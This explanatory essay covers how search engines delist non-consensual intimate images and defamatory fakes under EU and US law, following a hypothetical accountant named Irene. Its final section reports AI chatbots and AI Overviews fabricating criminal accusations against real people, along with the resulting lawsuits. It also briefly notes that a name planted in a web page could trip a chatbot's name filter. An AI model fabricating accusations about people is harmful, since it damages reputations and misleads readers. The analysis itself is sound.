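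Google published its 2025 risk assessments in December 2025, earlier than the EU's Digital Services Act required, as *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025). The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, reviews the main risks across all the very large services, and its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) has a section on measures for search engines. But the Act sets no target for how much non-consensual intimate imagery a search engine must find or how fast it must act.

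The six-monthly reports are less useful for search than for other services. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers January to June 2025, when authorities in EU countries sent Google 36 removal orders under the Act, all about YouTube. Google also counts the notices people send about illegal content on Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, including 930,825 about defamation on Maps. It gives median response times of under a day for Maps and YouTube. The tables of notices and response times have no column for Search, so they can't show how long somebody waits after reporting a search result.

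Google counts what Search removes or restricts on its own initiative, using five units: domains, hostnames, web addresses, images and "incidents". Adding the counts together would make little sense because one action against a domain can affect thousands of pages, while one image removal affects a single picture.

Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 31 orders from EU authorities in the first half of 2026, which Microsoft resolved in a median of nine hours. Only two concerned adult sexual material, and 16 were Belgian orders about prohibited products. Microsoft received no orders in the second half of 2024. But these reports cover content from Bing users, and Microsoft does not count the owners of websites it indexes as users. If Bing de-indexed the page with the fake of Irene at her request, the reports would not include that removal.

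This gap may narrow. In January 2025 a German court ruled under the Act that Google can be responsible for content in its search results once it knows about a violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. That case was about trademarks. Companies also now report in a common, machine-readable format, and the first such reports came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission. The format makes services easier to compare, but Bing's 2026 report still leaves out indexed pages. The Act's rules on research may help more, because they allow approved researchers to request internal data from very large services to study these risks.

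### Two engines with the same total

Internal data matters because the public totals are consistent with almost any level of success. The two hypothetical search engines below would both report acting on 268,899 images, the number from the Bing pilot.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Images acted on | 268,899 | 268,899 |
| Abusive images in its index | 300,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share found | 90% | 5% |
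| Views each removed image would have had in the next year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Views prevented | 2.7 million | 27,000 |
| Typical time in results before removal | 2 days | 200 days |
| Removed images that return within a year | 2%, or about 5,400 | 50%, or about 134,000 |

Engine B could easily report the higher total a year later, since it may remove the same image each time it returns. If an engine removes one picture of Irene at 50 successive addresses, its total may rise by 50. If the picture never returns after the first removal, the total rises by one, although Irene is far better off.

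A few other measures would separate the two engines:

- **Share found.** Auditors take a sample of people whose fakes they already know about, search for each name, and count how many fakes still appear.
- **Views.** The engine reports how often people saw an image in its results before it acted, with name searches counted separately. Google's claim of a 70% fall in exposure is the closest published figure, but it covers only searches that look for fakes.
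- **Time.** The engine gives the median delay between a report and a removal, and the delay for the slowest tenth of cases.
- **Returns.** Auditors check what share of removed pictures are back in the results for the same name after a month and after a year.
- **Mistakes.** Reviewers recheck a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed.

None of this requires naming a victim in public. Most of it needs staff time and access to logs. YouTube has for years published a comparable estimate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules.

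Social media companies publish little of this either. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, June 2026), a white paper on the reporting process from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, compared Google Search with Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X. It found that only Reddit and X clearly separate NCII from other sexual content in their public figures. Reddit received 137,536 reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. X received 76,392 in the second half of 2024.

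Mistaken removals need their own measure. In the last quarter of 2025, users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta later restored 750,000 items. The ratio of restorations to appeals, 84%, is not an error rate for all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision is wrong. The category is also much broader than NCII. But a company that published only the number of removals would have counted those 750,000 items as successes.

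### Asking Google to hide the picture

Google simplified its request process in February 2026. From the descriptions by Wong and by Çelebi (2026), in *Google launches new tool to remove non-consensual images*, a request by Irene would go roughly like this:

1. She finds the fake in Google's image results, opens the three-dot menu on it, chooses "remove result" and then "It shows a sexual image of me".
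2. She says whether the picture is real or a deepfake, and can add context if she wants to.
3. She selects any other images of her in the results and sends them all in the same form. She used to have to report each one separately.
4. She decides whether to turn on the filter for further explicit results in similar searches.
5. Google shows her links to organisations that offer emotional and legal support. She can follow the request in a hub called "Results about you", and gets an email when its status changes.

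If all twelve copies appear in the image results, she could report them all in one form. Bing still requires a form with the addresses of the page and the image, as Microsoft explained in 2024, but a successful request there also applies worldwide.

PPC Land noted that Google's announcement did not give the average review time or the share of requests it approves. The site also reports that Google's help pages allow removal on a less familiar ground, when results link a person to sexual material without justification. That might include some spam that uses a harassed woman's name as bait, even if the page has no explicit picture of her.

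Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting steps on all seven services between February and May 2026. Google has one of the most direct routes into a report and the most comprehensive list of support organisations, but no service gave a clear timeline for a decision or a way to ask follow-up questions. People can use Google's form without an account, although Google encourages them to sign in for "faster, more accurate help". Google also doesn't explain what happens to a picture during the review. Harlan and colleagues treat Google Search as bound by the US 48-hour rule, though it isn't settled whether the rule applies.

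Before filling in the form, Irene has to look for the fake and see it again, which may be the most unpleasant step. If an abusive partner has put spyware on her phone, he could also see her searches. Harlan and colleagues add that repeated searches for an image might push it up the results, though they give no measurements of this effect.

They also found that TikTok and X hide a reported post from the person who reported it while other users can still see it. Someone in Irene's position might open the app, not see the picture and wrongly conclude that it has been removed. She can check a Google removal by searching while signed out or by asking a friend to search.

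For the white paper, the researchers acted out the reporting process themselves, which they acknowledge can't reproduce what a person in crisis goes through. Crockett is also a consultant to StopNCII, whose staff checked the paper's summary of the service, so the paper's support for wider hash sharing is not fully independent. Anyone can easily check the paper's descriptions of menus and forms.

### What the people depicted report

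Research with survivors supports the complaint about getting no response. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which 95% of those interviewed were dissatisfied with how platforms responded. More than half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse got no response, and 41% had reported content more than three times to get one. The participants were domestic abuse survivors describing social media companies, so the percentages may not apply to Google's form. In interviews by Li and colleagues, which the white paper also cites, survivors wanted more human involvement in sensitive decisions. Reddit prevented one woman from reporting the man abusing her after she had repeatedly blocked him.

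In 2025, over 94% of the images that the Revenge Porn Helpline reported came down. That year its staff logged 225 cases in which a client's existing mental health condition had got worse, up from 111 in 2024, when the helpline began recording effects on clients. They also logged suicidal thoughts 50 times, down from 83, disruption at work 36 times and the breakdown of a relationship 25 times.

The figures show that a high removal rate and a rise in reported distress can occur together, so the removal rate can't be used as a measure of distress. They don't show that removal failed to help. Staff record what clients choose to mention, and a new system often captures more in its second year. Many clients will also have described their distress when they first made contact, before anyone had removed anything.

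None of this research measured people's wellbeing before and after delisting. Refuge and Li's team asked survivors about their experience of reporting, the helpline's published totals don't track individuals over time, and Harlan and colleagues studied menus and policies. Flynn's and McGlynn's interviews describe how the abuse hurts people, but they don't compare the same person before and after delisting.

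The helpline is well placed to make that comparison. It could ask clients who agree to take part a few standard questions about anxiety, sleep and work at first contact, and again three and twelve months later. Comparing people whose images Google had removed from its results with people still waiting would give a rough estimate of the benefit. The groups might differ in other ways, since a picture is easier to hide when it is on one site than on forty, so researchers would need to compare people whose images had spread about equally far.

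### Where delisting can and cannot help

The strongest case that delisting reduces harm is that it can stop employers, landlords and clients from finding the images when they search for a person's name. Some of the 36 helpline clients who reported disruption at work may have had an employer who found the images this way, but the number is unknown. Others may have been too distressed to work, and delisting does not directly relieve that distress.

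Delisting may also give people back some control. Irene can send one form and follow its progress, instead of writing to a foreign host that never replies. But Harlan and colleagues argue that opaque reporting systems repeat the loss of control that victims have already suffered. A refusal without a clear explanation could leave Irene feeling worse than before she asked.

De-indexing does not affect much of what people report to the helpline. Private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6% of the places where clients' images had been shared, while general pornography sites made up 26.8%. A student whose classmates share a fake of her in a group chat still has to attend seminars with them, even if Google de-indexes every public copy.

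Extortion made up 24% (1,059) of the helpline's direct cases in 2025, and more than half of the men who contacted it needed help with extortion. Typically, a gang persuades a man to undress on a video call, records him and copies his list of friends. It then threatens to send them the recording unless he pays. There is no page to delist, and the threat doesn't depend on strangers searching for his name. StopNCII can help only if the gang has sent him a copy of the recording.

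Delisting also can't repair relationships damaged by the abuse. Among the helpline's female clients whose relationship to the perpetrator was known, 53.2% named a current or former partner and 12% another person they knew. If a former partner sent the picture to mutual friends, removing it from the search results for a woman's name won't tell her which of them opened it. Of the 320 clients who said they had already gone to the police, 244 described a bad experience, such as victim-blaming or inaction.

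## Who decides that a defamatory fake is false?

Publishing a nude image of Irene without her consent wronged her whether the image was a photograph or made with a nudification tool, so a reviewer at Google doesn't have to find out which.

Suppose the foreign site also posts a video in which Irene takes cash from a client and agrees to leave some of his income off a tax return. A fake could wrongly end her career, but if the video is real, her next employer has good reason to want to see it. Somebody has to decide whether the video is real before anyone hides the page, and Europe and the United States divide that job differently.

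### What a person must prove in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this question in *TU, RE v Google LLC* (2022). TU ran a group of investment companies, and RE was his partner. In 2015 a website run by a New York company published three articles criticising the group's investment model. One carried photographs of TU driving a luxury car, in a helicopter and in front of a plane. The couple told Google that the articles were false and that the publisher was blackmailing them. Other people had accused the publisher of offering to delete hostile reports for money. Google refused to delist the articles, saying it didn't know whether they were accurate.

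Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought it unfair to leave the whole burden of proof on either side. It suggested that people should first seek at least a provisional ruling against the publisher, where they could reasonably do so. The CJEU rejected that condition and divided the work as follows:

1. The person must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, or that a part of it is, as long as that part is not minor in relation to the whole.
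2. They need to supply only the evidence that one could reasonably expect them to find. They don't normally need a court decision when they make the request.
3. The search engine must consider that evidence, but it doesn't have to look for facts itself or ask the publisher for its side.
4. If the evidence is sufficient, the engine must delist the page. The same applies if the person has a court decision against the publisher which finds, at least provisionally, that a significant part is inaccurate.
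5. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious from the evidence, the engine may keep the link. The person can then go to a data protection authority or a court, which can make its own checks.
6. Once the engine knows about such proceedings, it must add a warning about them to the search result.

The judges did not define "manifestly", but they contrasted it with cases where the inaccuracy "is not obvious". So the test appears to be whether somebody who reads only what Irene sends could see that the claim is false. The test covers facts, not opinions, so Irene could try to disprove a claim that she took €5,000, but not a claim that she is greedy.

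The judges worried that an engine with a duty to investigate would delist pages almost automatically to avoid the work, the same incentive Keller described to the US Senate. But without that duty, some people with a true complaint will lose because they can't prove it quickly.

Proof that a significant part of a page is false ends the weighing of interests, because the public's right to information then no longer counts in favour of keeping the page. This applies even to a page about a minister, although public figures normally have to tolerate more exposure than private people.

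In May 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that TU and RE had not given Google the necessary evidence of falsity (Etteldorf, 2023, *Federal Court of Justice rules on de-referencing of search listings and thumbnails*). Two months earlier a Munich court had dismissed another claim, holding that a search engine does not have to delist an article merely because someone asserts that it is false (*Endurteil v. 22.03.2023*, 2023).

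### Pictures without their article

TU and RE did win on the photographs, which Google had shown as thumbnails in image searches for the couple's names. The CJEU held that displaying pictures this way is separate from what the publisher does, so each thumbnail has to be weighed on its own. That assessment includes any text the engine shows directly beside the thumbnail, but not the article around the original picture.

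In the article, the photos of the helicopter and the car supported an argument about managers who lived well while investors worried. As thumbnails, they conveyed almost no information, so the German court ordered Google to remove them. The order had little practical value by then, because Google had stopped showing the thumbnails by September 2017 and the articles had gone offline by June 2018.

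Google told the CJEU that since 2018 it has shown a shortened page title and part of the address under each thumbnail. That could change the result in later cases because, as Etteldorf notes, the German court's reasoning depended on the lack of context.

*An accurate thumbnail of European data protection and search engine indexing* criticises this line of rulings, arguing that the CJEU may have created special law for search engines without tying it closely enough to the text of the data protection rules. That makes it harder to predict how a court would treat a new kind of material, such as a fabricated video.

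### The test applied to Irene's video

None of these cases involved a deepfake, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of the test, not a record of court rulings.

| What Irene sends Google | What it proves | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that she never took a bribe | Only that she denies it | Refusal |
| A score from software that detects fakes | That one program classed the video as fake | Uncertain |
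| Travel records showing she was abroad on the date in the video | That she could not have been there | Delisting, if the date is part of the claim |
| The original recording, in which she hands the client a brochure | How somebody made the fake | Delisting |
| A provisional court ruling against the site that the video is fake | That a judge found it false, at least at first sight | Delisting |

The third and fourth rows depend on luck. If the forger leaves out the date and the place, Irene's travel records can't disprove the fake. If he starts from her portrait instead of a recording, there is no original recording to find. A vague fake is therefore harder to disprove than a detailed one, though it may look less convincing.

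Dishonest people can use detection software to pass off real videos as fake. Suppose ten programs each wrongly flag 5% of real videos, and their errors are independent. Somebody filmed taking a bribe could run the recording through all ten, and the chance that at least one flags it as fake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They could then send Google only that result. A score would be stronger evidence if Google chose the program itself, but it has no duty to do so.

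The government minister from the earlier example can more easily show that a fake is false. She has an official diary, security staff who can say where she was, and journalists who will investigate at no charge to her. Irene needs a quick decision more than the minister does and has far less evidence, so a test that is formally the same for both favours the minister.

Irene might have a better chance of getting the still picture delisted from the image results, because an image of a woman holding an envelope gives people little information. But if Google shows the title "Accountant takes cash bribe" beneath it, the title also counts in the weighing, because it makes the thumbnail more damaging and lets Google argue that the picture informs the public.

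### The United States: a judgment that binds only the author

US law starts from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *California Supreme Court Rules That Section 230 of Communications Decency Act Prevents* explains that this generally rules out damages and injunctions against services for hosting such material or giving access to it. Search engines give such access. Because the protection depends on somebody else having supplied the content, it is harder to apply when an AI system writes the accusation.

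Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found it beside words about indecency with a child. He had nothing to do with any such case. Google's extract had run together two neighbouring entries in a legal bulletin. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a US federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else. In Europe, by contrast, Google has been legally responsible for what a name search displays since the *Google Spain* ruling.

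In *Hassell v. Bird*, Dawn Hassell, a lawyer, sued a former client, Ava Bird, for defamation over hostile Yelp reviews. Hassell won by default because Bird did not defend the case. Manatt's *California Supreme Court Gives Yelp a Positive Review* puts the award at $557,918.85. The judge also ordered Yelp, which Hassell had not sued, to remove the reviews within seven business days.

Yelp refused. An appeal court upheld the order in 2016, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 2018. Goldman (2018), in *The California Supreme Court Didn't Ruin Section 230 (Today)*, describes the vote as 3-1-3. Three justices relied on Section 230, and three would have let the order stand. The deciding justice relied on narrower due process grounds (Nair, 2018, *Fewer Remedies In Calif. For Targets Of Defamatory Reviews*), which left the reach of the immunity uncertain.

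So an American who proves a libel can get an order against its author, but usually can't force a search engine to act on it. Google often acts on such judgments voluntarily, a practice forgers have exploited. Google's practice would help Irene if she could identify whoever posted the video, or if a court let her sue an unknown defendant.

A court ruling doesn't fully settle whether a fake is false, though. When a defendant never appears, the judge hears only one side, and Goldman calls the way Hassell notified Bird of the lawsuit dubious. A European court can also issue a provisional ruling after hearing little from the publisher, which the search engine must then obey. Both systems give great weight to rulings that may rest on untested claims.

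| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, no court ruling | Engine must delist for name searches | Engine may choose to act |
| Ruling against the author or publisher | Engine must delist if the ruling finds a significant part inaccurate | Engine may choose to act |
| Weak evidence | Engine may refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or court | Engine may refuse, and a lawsuit against it will usually fail |
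| Extracts and thumbnails | Engine answers for them separately | Section 230 usually protects the engine |

### When the same lie comes back in another form

Proving one page false does not deal with its copies. Changing a few words can reverse the meaning of a defamatory post, whereas a variant of a sexual fake is still a sexual fake. For example, posts headlined "Accountant takes bribe" and "Fake video claims accountant took bribe" may include the same clip.

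In 2019 the CJEU ruled that national courts may order a host to remove comments identical to ones already declared illegal, and in some circumstances equivalent ones (*Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited*, 2019). The case was brought by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who had chaired the Austrian Greens. According to EUbusiness, equivalent comments must differ so little in wording that the host can find them with software, without making its own assessment. The order can also apply worldwide, within the limits of international law. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reports the criticism that this is hard to reconcile with *Google v CNIL*, in which the same court held days earlier that search engines need not delist worldwide.

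German judges have gone further. On television in 2010, the author Thilo Sarrazin got the surname of another guest, Aygül Özkan, wrong. Renate Künast, a Green politician, told him that integration begins with a German like him remembering a colleague's name. Since 2015, Facebook users have shared a picture of Künast with an invented quote saying that integration begins when Germans learn Turkish. Meta, Facebook's owner, deleted the copies she reported, but others stayed up at different web addresses.

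Künast sued Meta in 2021. A Frankfurt court ordered the company to find every variant of the fake, and the appeal court largely agreed in 2024. Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook* reports that, by Meta's account, software alone can't do this, so it would need moderators. Künast replied that a private person can't hire 30 people to search the world for such posts.

The same appeal court applied the idea to deepfakes in March 2025, in a case about fake advertisements that used the face of Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter. MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* explains that once a host has been notified of one infringing post, it must also block posts with equivalent content without waiting for another notice. SKW Schwarz, the firm that represented von Hirschhausen, calls the duty proactive and says it covers more than posts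 with identical text and pictures.

The facts in this case were easy to establish. Von Hirschhausen knew whether he had made the advertisement, and nobody had a serious interest in arguing that he had. Irene also knows the truth about the envelope, but her denial doesn't settle the question, because a guilty accountant would deny it just as firmly.

### From copies to checks before publication

The CJEU's ruling in *Russmedia* (2025) arose from an advertisement posted on a Romanian marketplace in 2018. It falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), before publication an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has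 that person's explicit consent. It must also try to stop other sites copying the advertisement. The usual protection for hosts doesn't excuse it from these duties.

This check largely avoids the question of truth, because the operator asks who is posting and whether the person agreed. That works for nude pictures and for advertisements about somebody's sex life, but it works badly for an accusation of bribery, since no one consents to an accusation, whether it is true or false.

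Keller (2026) warns in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* that people will recast defamation complaints as data protection claims to get around the safeguards in the Digital Services Act. She warns that platforms would then remove lawful posts to avoid legal risk, and the people who wrote them might never be told. She doubts that courts can easily confine the ruling to marketplaces. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) considers both a broad and a narrow reading of the ruling possible.

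On October 27, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice paused Künast's case and referred questions on six points to the CJEU. They include whether a social network is fully responsible under data protection law for what users post, and whether it must check similar posts by hand or only with software.

| Ruling | Who it binds | What starts the duty | Could it reach search results? |
|---|---|---|---|
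| *TU, RE v Google* | Search engines | A request with evidence | It already does |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Hosts | A court order about illegal content | Perhaps, if a national court makes a similar order |
| Von Hirschhausen | Hosts, in one German appeal court's view | Notice of one post | Not directly |
| *Russmedia* | Marketplace operators | The intended publication of sensitive data | Probably not ordinary results |

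The main obstacle to extending *Russmedia* to search results is the CJEU's ruling in *GC and Others* that a search engine doesn't have to vet pages before listing them. Advertisements above the results are closer to *Russmedia*, because the search company accepts them from a customer and publishes them itself. No ruling has yet settled whether the company must check them first.

The Mosley orders are the nearest precedent for hiding variants in search results, but they covered fixed photographs. An engine ordered to hide every page that makes the same accusation against Irene would have to read every page that mentions the accusation, including those that defend her.

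### Hiding the claim or putting a correction above it

A search engine could also leave the fake in place and rank a correction above it. This avoids burying a page that turns out to be true and lets readers judge the evidence themselves. EU law already has partly similar rules on old criminal proceedings and on warnings about pending disputes.

The warning is a modest remedy. It shows only that a dispute exists, and a minister who really took the bribe can also get one by starting proceedings. But a wrong warning does less damage than a wrong delisting, because the page stays in the results.

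The film piracy experiment suggested that the order of results matters. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported a similar effect on opinion from five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted preferences by 20% or more.

In experiments that the political scientist Emily Thorson published in 2016, however, people who read a damaging false claim about a politician and then a correction still thought worse of the politician, even when they believed the correction. Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in 2024 that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, mainly when the search returned poor sources. None of these experiments tested ranking a correction above a fake in search results for a private person's name.

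The choice probably depends on how many searchers have already heard the accusation. Let h be that share, b the damage to a searcher's opinion of Irene if nobody corrects the claim, and c the damage that remains after a correction. Hiding everything costs h × b per searcher, because people who have heard the story find nothing to put them right. A correction costs c, because everyone now reads about the accusation. Hiding does less damage when

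h < c / b

With invented values of b = 10 and c = 3, hiding is better if fewer than 30% of searchers have heard the claim. The table gives the total damage among 100 searchers if two have heard the claim about Irene and 80 have heard the one about the minister.

| What the results show | Irene | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| The fake alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A correction above the fake | 300 | 300 |
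| Neither | 20 | 800 |

The model overstates the benefit of corrections because it assumes that everyone reads them. It also understates the benefit of hiding in the minister's case, because many people who search for her will have seen a correction in the news.

Künast's experience shows that corrections may do little to stop a claim from spreading. She published one on Facebook in 2015, and fact-checkers at the German newsroom CORRECTIV addressed the misquotation more than once, but it was still circulating years later, according to *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026). It might have spread further without the corrections. It spread mostly through Facebook, where people could see it without searching for it.

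There may be no correction for a search engine to rank. Irene could write one herself, but that would put the word "bribe" beside her name on a page she controls. A search engine could reduce that problem by showing the correction only to people who search for her name together with the accusation, and showing neither the correction nor the video to people who search for her name alone. It would still need proof that the video is false before hiding anything from the recruiter.

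## Does delisting still protect people when an AI system gives the answer?

The recruiter may now learn about Irene without opening any result. For many searches, Google puts an AI Overview, a summary that a language model generates, above the links, and some people ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT instead. If the answer accuses Irene of taking a bribe, removing a link from the search results may not help, depending on where the accusation came from.

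### Retrieved, learned or made up

AI search features usually turn a question into one or more searches, collect pages from an index and pass their text to a model, which writes an answer with links. Delisting should help if the AI feature uses the same filtered results as ordinary search. Canada's privacy commissioner is not relying on that, and his court application also covers text in Google's AI Mode.

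Delisting hides a page only from searches that include the person's name. Suppose the recruiter asks whether anybody at Irene's firm has faced a bribery allegation. The question doesn't contain her name, so the foreign site's page can still come up, and the model can copy her name from it into the answer. AI Mode may make this more likely, because it splits one question into several related searches, and some of them may omit the name. De-indexing removes the page from all Google searches, but another company's chatbot may use a different index.

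A model can also repeat something it learned from web text during training. Delisting has no effect on this, because the information is now in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Deleting the page at source doesn't change an existing model either, and the developer may train the next one on a stored copy. Models mostly memorise text that recurs often, so Irene is fairly safe from this, but a fabricated story about the minister might appear on thousands of pages and be memorised.

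Sometimes an AI system makes an accusation that appears on no page, so there is nothing to delist. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence (Euronews, 2025). None of that was true, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which would give a neighbour more reason to believe the rest.

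Other errors mix retrieved sources with invented claims. In January 2026, AI Overviews linked a Munich publishing house to subscription scams when someone searched for its name and the German word for a scam. The publisher said the text had mixed in information about unrelated companies. The overview cited a law firm's warning, but delisting that article would have been the wrong remedy, because the warning may have been fair to the companies it was about. The judgment by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, records that Google's autocomplete suggested the search to people who typed the company's name, so someone with no suspicions could have reached the accusation in one click.

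### What people do with a summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers nearly 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who let researchers record their browsing. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked a source inside the summary about 1% of the time.

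If an AI summary wrongly accuses Irene, hardly any readers will open the source and notice the mistake. A snippet in an ordinary list of search results can mislead people too, but it appears beside other results and clearly comes from one site.

The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't show that summaries caused people to click less. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others, and people who ask a simple factual question may rarely click anyway. Pew found that only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, against 53% of searches of ten words or more. In early 2025, a recruiter who typed only Irene's first name and surname would probably have seen ordinary links, while one who typed a full question about her was much more likely to get a summary. Google has changed the feature since then, so these percentages may be out of date.

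For a sexual deepfake, fewer clicks could help Irene, because fewer people would see the picture. But people who want to see it will not be satisfied with a text summary. A summary can also hurt her without showing the picture, if a recruiter learns from it that explicit images of her are online.

Researchers could test whether delisted pages still influence AI answers by recruiting people who have won a delisting and agree to take part:

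1. Ask each AI system about the person by name, with web search switched on.
2. Ask about the accusation without using the name.
3. Repeat both questions with web search switched off, which separates what the model learned in training from what it retrieves.
4. Compare the answers with those about similar people whose pages are still listed.

They would need to ask each question many times, because the answers vary. If the accusation appears in 5% of answers, someone who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰), and someone who asks 60 times has about a 5% chance.

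### The disputes over false answers

| Dispute | False claim in the answer | Who reportedly saw it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host was involved in embezzlement | One journalist, who checked it | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Holmen's complaint against OpenAI | A father murdered two of his sons | Holmen himself | Pending in early 2026, with the Irish regulator leading |
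| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general had sued a solar company | Customers who then cancelled | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026 |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | A publisher ran subscription scams | People who searched for the company | Injunction in May 2026, and Google said it would appeal |
| Starbuck v. Google | An activist had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record | Up to 2.8 million users, by the AI's own count | Proceeding to discovery since July 2026 |
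| Keene v. Google | An author was serving a life sentence | People named in the complaint | Amended complaint filed in October 2026 |

Mark Walters, a radio host, lost his defamation case against OpenAI for reasons that would not apply to every victim. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and the answer falsely connected Walters with embezzlement. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) describes the Georgia court's three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not prove any damages. The first ground might not apply if the reader were a recruiter who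 had seen no warnings and checked nothing.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has much better evidence of harm. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. One customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained the mistake. The company alleges that none of the sources the AI Overview cited contained the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company has evidence of losses and does not appear to be a public figure. The January ruling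 decided only which court would hear the case.

Irene would struggle to produce evidence like this. Wolf River's customers explained why they were leaving, but a recruiter who rejects her after reading an AI answer will probably not mention it.

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025. The Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss the case in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not find Google liable, because the only question at that stage was whether Starbuck could possibly win. She distinguished the case from Walters's, which the Georgia court had decided after the parties exchanged evidence, and noted that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the claim.

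Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. His figure of 2.8 million users came from Google's own AI, and Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant falsehood. The judge let the figure stand until discovery, when both sides must hand over evidence. Discovery could also show what Google did after its legal department received two letters from him, both before the first of the 22 statements.

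The effect of a complaint is also central to the case of James Keene, who worked undercover for the FBI. Keene complained to Google in May 2025 that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. He says the company apologised privately. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, by his account, an Overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026 and others made different false claims about him into late September. None of this is proven. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports Google's defence that ordinary users who had seen its disclaimers would not take the Overviews as fact. In September the federal judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, and let part of the case continue.

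If Keene is right, AI answers have a worse version of the problem with web addresses. A page that a search engine removes should stay removed at that address, but an AI system writes a new answer each time, so the false claim can return in different words on a later search.

Section 230 protected Google in Colin O'Kroley's case, but Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect AI-generated content. In the Starbuck case, Google's motion challenged his evidence of publication, malice and damage and did not rely on Section 230.

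The Munich court went furthest, holding that an AI Overview is Google's own content, so the protections for hosts and search engines do not apply. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information and had to act only after learning of an obvious violation, which is how German courts treat ordinary results. The judges disagreed, partly because the text contained claims found in no source and because treating it like a list of results would leave victims without a remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. They also rejected Google's argument that users can check the links, as Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the AI's mistake ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

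If higher courts agree, a German in Irene's position could get an order against a false AI answer more easily than against a link to a false page, because Google would be responsible for its own words even if it had not first received proof that they were obviously false. Each violation of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The Munich publishers still had to sue. Google told them that the email address they had used could not handle complaints, then asked for more information after they filled in its form. Eight days after their first letter, the answer was still much the same. Google later replaced it with one that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other company.

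Only individuals can use the GDPR, not companies. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy group filed for Holmen in Norway, argues that OpenAI broke the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. It asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. The Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending about ten months after filing it. A similar argument might work in Canada, because an AI answer that adds an accusation can't be excused there as a faithful reproduction of a false page.

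### Filtering a name

The quickest fix is to filter the output. The company adds a name to a list, and software checks each answer as the model produces it and stops or replaces any that contains the name. This works whether the accusation came from a web page, came from the training data or was fabricated.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever an answer was about to include the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names caused the same error, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier produced false accusations against both men.

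If 40 people share Irene's name, a filter that matches only the name removes all 40 from the chatbot's answers. A teacher could not ask the chatbot to sort a class list that includes the name, and somebody could hide the name in a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising it. A refusal may also make a recruiter suspicious. A filter on the minister's name would hide her voting record along with the invented bribe.

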